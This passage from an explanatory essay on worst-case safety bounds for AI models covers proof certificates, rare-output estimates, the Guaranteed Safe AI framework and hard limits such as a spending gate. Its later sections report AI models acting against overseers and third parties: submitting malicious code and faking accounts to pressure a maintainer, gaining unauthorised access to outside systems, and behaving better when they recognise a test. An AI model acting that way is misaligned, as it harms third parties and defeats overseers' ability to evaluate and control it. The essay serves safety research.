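These are again lower limits, but the safe prompts in the table also give an upper limit. BEAVER proved 142 of 300 toxicity prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, so by the same formula at least 41% of the set is safe and at most 59% is risky. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved only one prompt safe, so the upper limit is close to 100%.

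These figures combine a proof of the verdict on each of 300 prompts with a statistical inference from those prompts to the whole set. They don't cover new kinds of instruction that an attacker might write, because those fall outside the set. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, other researchers have produced statistical certificates for bias, multi-turn conversations and the choice of tools by AI agents, but those rely on sampled responses as well as sampled prompts.

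BEAVER can also test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts from two models and examined those whose draft code was secure. For 22% of these chains from one model and 49% from the other, the final answer provably had a more than 10% chance of being insecure, which someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed.

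### Estimates of very rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often random inputs make a small transformer produce a particular output when that output is too rare for ordinary sampling to detect.

One group of methods uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a given output. Suppose one in a billion random inputs triggers the output. A sampler that favours tokens likely to trigger it might find a trigger in one of every ten tries, with each trigger appearing 100 million times as often as it would in random sampling. Counting each one as a hundred-millionth of a hit recovers the true rate of one in a billion. The other group fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would produce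 the output, without searching for a trigger.

The error measure is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate five times too low scores 2.4, and one 25 times too high scores 2.3. For two small models, the best method was a form of importance sampling, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.2, while the best method based on internal activity averaged 3.8 and 4.9. So even the importance sampling estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of five or more.

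*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how each group of methods typically fails. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. Methods based on internal activity tend to overestimate, because real activity has more extreme values than the fitted distribution. The paper splits the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion. The paper also proposes a new error measure, since the right penalty depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm does more harm.

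In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful response, track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extend the trend to deployment, where a model receives far more prompts than they tested. Nazeri and colleagues class this work and Wu and Hilton's as estimates without theoretical guarantees. The extrapolation also shares a weakness with the extreme-value method for option prices. If one secret phrase unlocks harmful responses and no test prompt comes close to it, the trend will not reflect it.

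## What a worst-case bound for a large model would need

The certificates for language models cover small classifiers, single prompts or a fixed distribution of prompts. An AI agent is a language model that also acts, calling tools such as a web browser or a payment system over many steps. Bounding the harm it can do would take much more than these certificates provide. The bounds for dispatch networks had five parts, and a bound for an agent would need a counterpart to each.

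| Ingredient | Dispatch network | Language model acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded input domain | Each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum | Every message, web page and tool result it may receive |
| Violation computed from the output | Megawatts above a limit | Harm, which depends on facts outside the output |
| Tractable network | Up to 670 ReLUs for an exact answer | Millions of smooth units, plus attention |
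| Model of the consequences | Power-flow equations | Software, markets and people |
| Verifier whose gap closes | Exact answers on grids of up to 1,354 buses | Bounds for one prompt and responses of up to 32 tokens |

### Inputs without a natural range

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model that Wadhwa and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁸ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. That number alone does not rule out a bound, because a verifier can handle a box of loads, which contains infinitely many load patterns. Nearby loads lead to similar dispatches, so one calculation can cover a whole region. Prompts are less regular, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request.

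A box wide enough to hold every token's embedding at each of the 1,000 positions would contain every prompt, but current methods would give very loose bounds over it. Even for a three-layer classifier, Shi and colleagues could certify only changes far too small to reach the nearest word that alters the label.

An operator can shrink the domain by restricting what the model receives. A refund assistant might accept only a reason code from a list of 20 and an amount of up to $500. If amounts are in whole cents, there are about a million possible inputs, few enough to run the model on every one. But people use language models largely because they accept free text, and an agent also reads web pages and emails that strangers wrote.

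### Why harm has no formula

A line overload is the flow minus the rating, so a verifier can add it as a final layer of the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write down. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. The same output, "Take two tablets every six hours", may be right for one patient and dangerous for another who already takes a similar drug. The paper also considers a rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but reliably extracting beliefs from a neural network is difficult. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

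An automatic classifier's score can serve as a proxy for harm, as it did in the toxicity tests of Wadhwa and colleagues. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may match human judgement in normal situations but fail once something optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A worst-case search is an optimisation of this kind. It would find the texts with the highest scores, including harmless ones that the classifier misjudges, and miss harmful texts with low scores. The resulting bound could be valid for the score without being a bound on harm.

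Learning the rule from people's choices does not remove the difficulty, because different descriptions of what people want can fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical as well as practical limits. Young shows that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. This result alone does not rule out verification in practice, since exact verification of ReLU networks is also hard in general and researchers have still solved many particular cases.

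### Millions of smooth units

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward units each, or about 2.3 million units, and it applies all of them to every token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore involves about 2.3 billion unit values, plus the attention heads. The largest dispatch network with a known exact worst case has 670 ReLUs.

Size alone would not rule out a proof, since α,β-CROWN settled every check on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But those checks covered only a neighbourhood of one image. Unlike a ReLU, each of Llama's units also multiplies the output of a smooth function by a second quantity that depends on the same input. The network therefore cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces, so a MILP cannot represent it exactly, and a verifier has to bound the products, as it does for AC power.

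Some researchers hope to avoid this by replacing the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and expressed it in Python. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. But there may be no similarly short algorithm for a language model's knowledge of medicine or law. Even for the toy transformer of Gross and colleagues, the parts nobody could explain weakened the shorter proofs.

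### From one decision to a long task

An agent's action usually affects its next input, as a steering decision does for an aircraft. The agent runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. If each of 50 tool calls can return ten different results, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Bak and Tran could trace aircraft collisions backwards because a few numbers describe the state and a formula describes the motion. The state of an agent's task is harder to describe because it includes the files the agent has changed and the people it has written to.

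Small errors in the model of the surroundings also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a proof shows that an agent obeys a rule for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The agent then obeys the rule in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1%, the formula gives a lower limit on the probability of 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Keeping that limit at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.001%. The real probability may be higher because many errors in the model do no harm.

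### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, that is meant to supply the missing ingredients. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
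- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The certificates for dispatch networks fit this pattern. The power-flow equations are the world model, the limits are the specification, and the MILP solver is the verifier.

The paper ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give. Verifiers range from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for bad inputs are levels 4 and 5. A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and the researchers consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and causal models that experts have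 audited, to models proved to agree with the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model because the specifications hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a description of everything people might want in every context.

The verifier can check each output instead of analysing the network's weights. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, describes such a "gatekeeper" in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI system must deliver a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. The hybrid dispatch solver already does something similar by checking each proposed dispatch against a lower bound on cost.

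Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge designers can calculate stresses from known equations, and critics of the proposal doubt that AI agents have anything equivalent.

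### Whether a useful world model is possible

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies that the world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model might show only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is enough to prove that the temperature stays within a safety limit of 60 degrees, but it is too loose for a limit of 40, even though it may still be true. The certified ceiling of 382,000 MW for one dispatch network was too loose in the same way.

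This reply works better for temperatures than for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. If the set contains everything a person might do, it includes following an agent's advice with disastrous results, and hardly any agent that talks to people could be proved safe. If the set is narrower, someone has to show that real people never act outside it. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could build such a set for human psychology, and the proposal has no worked example.

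Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs to predict only what happens along one path, and can choose a path that is easy to predict, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take.

In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but argues that many papers claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls the proposal "vaporware" and objects that its advocates choose well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility but refer to AI systems that use natural language when they argue that the work is important. Another commenter considers "vaporware" unfair because the proposal was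 less than a year old and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and others were funding projects to test it.

Hatfield-Dodds also finds it odd that advocates plan to monitor systems while they run, since a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This objection is weaker, because any guarantee that depends on a world model needs a check that the model still applies, just as a dispatch certificate needs a check that the loads are inside its domain.

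How hard a bound is to verify depends heavily on the specification, as DNA synthesis illustrates. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That would take a reliable model of how molecules cause disease. In Omohundro's far more modest version, a safety board lists the allowed sequences and a gatekeeper ensures that the machine makes nothing else. A small program can do that today, although it would also block every harmless new sequence until the board approved it.

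### Cheaper proofs in 2025 and 2026

The verifier has improved the most since the proposal appeared. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's Claude model wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days of largely autonomous work. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

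World models and specifications have not improved as quickly as proof methods. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but others share it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Better proof methods do not provide a formula for harm or a model of the people an agent deals with.

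### Proofs about code that a model writes or checks

The largest demonstration so far concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee assumes a simplified model of the processor and operating system.

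These are worst-case guarantees over every input under 64 MB. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, far more than the number of possible 1,000-token prompts. Proofs can cover them all because programmers write code with a recognisable structure. If a loop checks before each step that it is still inside a block of memory, one argument about a single step covers every length of input. Training does not organise a network's weights in this way.

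The code also had clear specifications. Claude derived most of them from existing tests, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language article, adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to a published standard written years earlier. No comparable document defines what an AI agent should do in every situation.

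The proofs guarantee nothing about Claude's behaviour. A model that writes a flawless proof may later misuse a password, and the proof would still be valid. A proof about the software that runs a language model would have the same limit. It could guarantee that the program never crashes, but not that the model never writes dangerous instructions. The main benefit for AI agents is indirect, because proofs that are easy to produce make it practical to verify the small programs that restrict what an agent can do.

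### A spending cap

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies but wants to limit its spending to $1,000. Instead of proving anything about the agent, the company gives a small program, the gate, sole access to its bank account. The gate stores the total spent so far, S, which starts at 0. When the agent requests a payment of p dollars, the gate follows two rules:

- if p is positive and S + p is at most 1,000, it makes the payment and adds p to S;
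- otherwise, it refuses.

If S is at most 1,000 before a request, it is still at most 1,000 afterwards, because the gate either leaves S unchanged or raises it to a value it has just checked against the cap. S therefore stays within the cap after any number of requests. In feedback control, the range from 0 to 1,000 is called forward-invariant. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds for a model of any size and for any prompt. Someone who tricks the agent could probably make it spend the full amount, in which case the true worst case is also $1,000 and the gap is zero.

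A carelessly written gate could let spending exceed the cap. Without the condition that p is positive, a request for −$500 would reduce S and allow further spending. If S is $600 and two copies of the gate each check a $300 request at the same moment, both will approve and the total will reach $1,200. A limit of $100 per payment would not bound the total, and 50 agents with separate caps could spend $50,000 between them. The gate is small enough that a programmer can prove it has no such errors.

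The cap covers only payments from that account. The agent could still accept a contract by email that obliges the company to pay $100,000 next year, spend $20 on something illegal, or do harm without spending anything. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found an attempt at the last of these while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but a spending cap would not have stopped it.

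### Hard limits and fallbacks in practice

UK AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes UK AISI made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. The institute's stated principle is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This applies the idea behind the spending cap to network connections. However, an agent without internet access cannot do many of the tasks people want it for.

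A hard limit works only if every action has to pass through it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A proof that the code enforcing a limit is correct would not have helped if the traffic never passed through that code.

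The operator also has to decide what happens after a refusal. The hybrid dispatch solver hands over to a conventional solver, which always returns a permitted answer. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules that still holds outside the conditions covered by the full set. A purchasing agent can pass a refused payment to a person. But an agent halfway through moving a hospital's database may have no safe place to stop, so refusing the next step could itself do harm.

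### Averages and worst cases from current evaluations

Evaluations of today's large models mostly provide failure rates and examples of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate on that test is about 10% to 36%. The attack on the software project is the worst violation observed, but there is no certified bound, so the model might do something much worse under other conditions.

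Even the worst observed violation is uncertain for an agent, because a worse one may have gone unnoticed. A computer can calculate a line overload immediately, whereas evidence of an agent's misbehaviour may be anywhere in a long transcript. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious.

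That search is good evidence of what had already happened, within the limits of the filter and the reviewer. It does not give a failure rate of four in 481 million, because in most of the transcripts the model may have had no opportunity to break into anything.

### Models that recognise a test

Statistical guarantees assume that test inputs resemble the inputs in actual use. A dispatch network receives only loads, so it cannot distinguish a test from a real afternoon with the same loads. A language model's test inputs often contain clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a task that seems designed to tempt it. If the model behaves better when it notices them, 3,000 tests without a violation still bound its failure rate on similar tests, but its failure rate in real use could be much higher. Monitoring the model in real use might reveal the difference, but according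 to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

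Test awareness matters for a safety estimate only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, where internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

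A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

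The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI incident in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

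A proof over all inputs would avoid this problem because it would cover both test prompts and real ones. A gate also avoids it, within its narrower scope. The spending cap blocks any payment that would take the total above $1,000, whether or not the agent treats the money as real.
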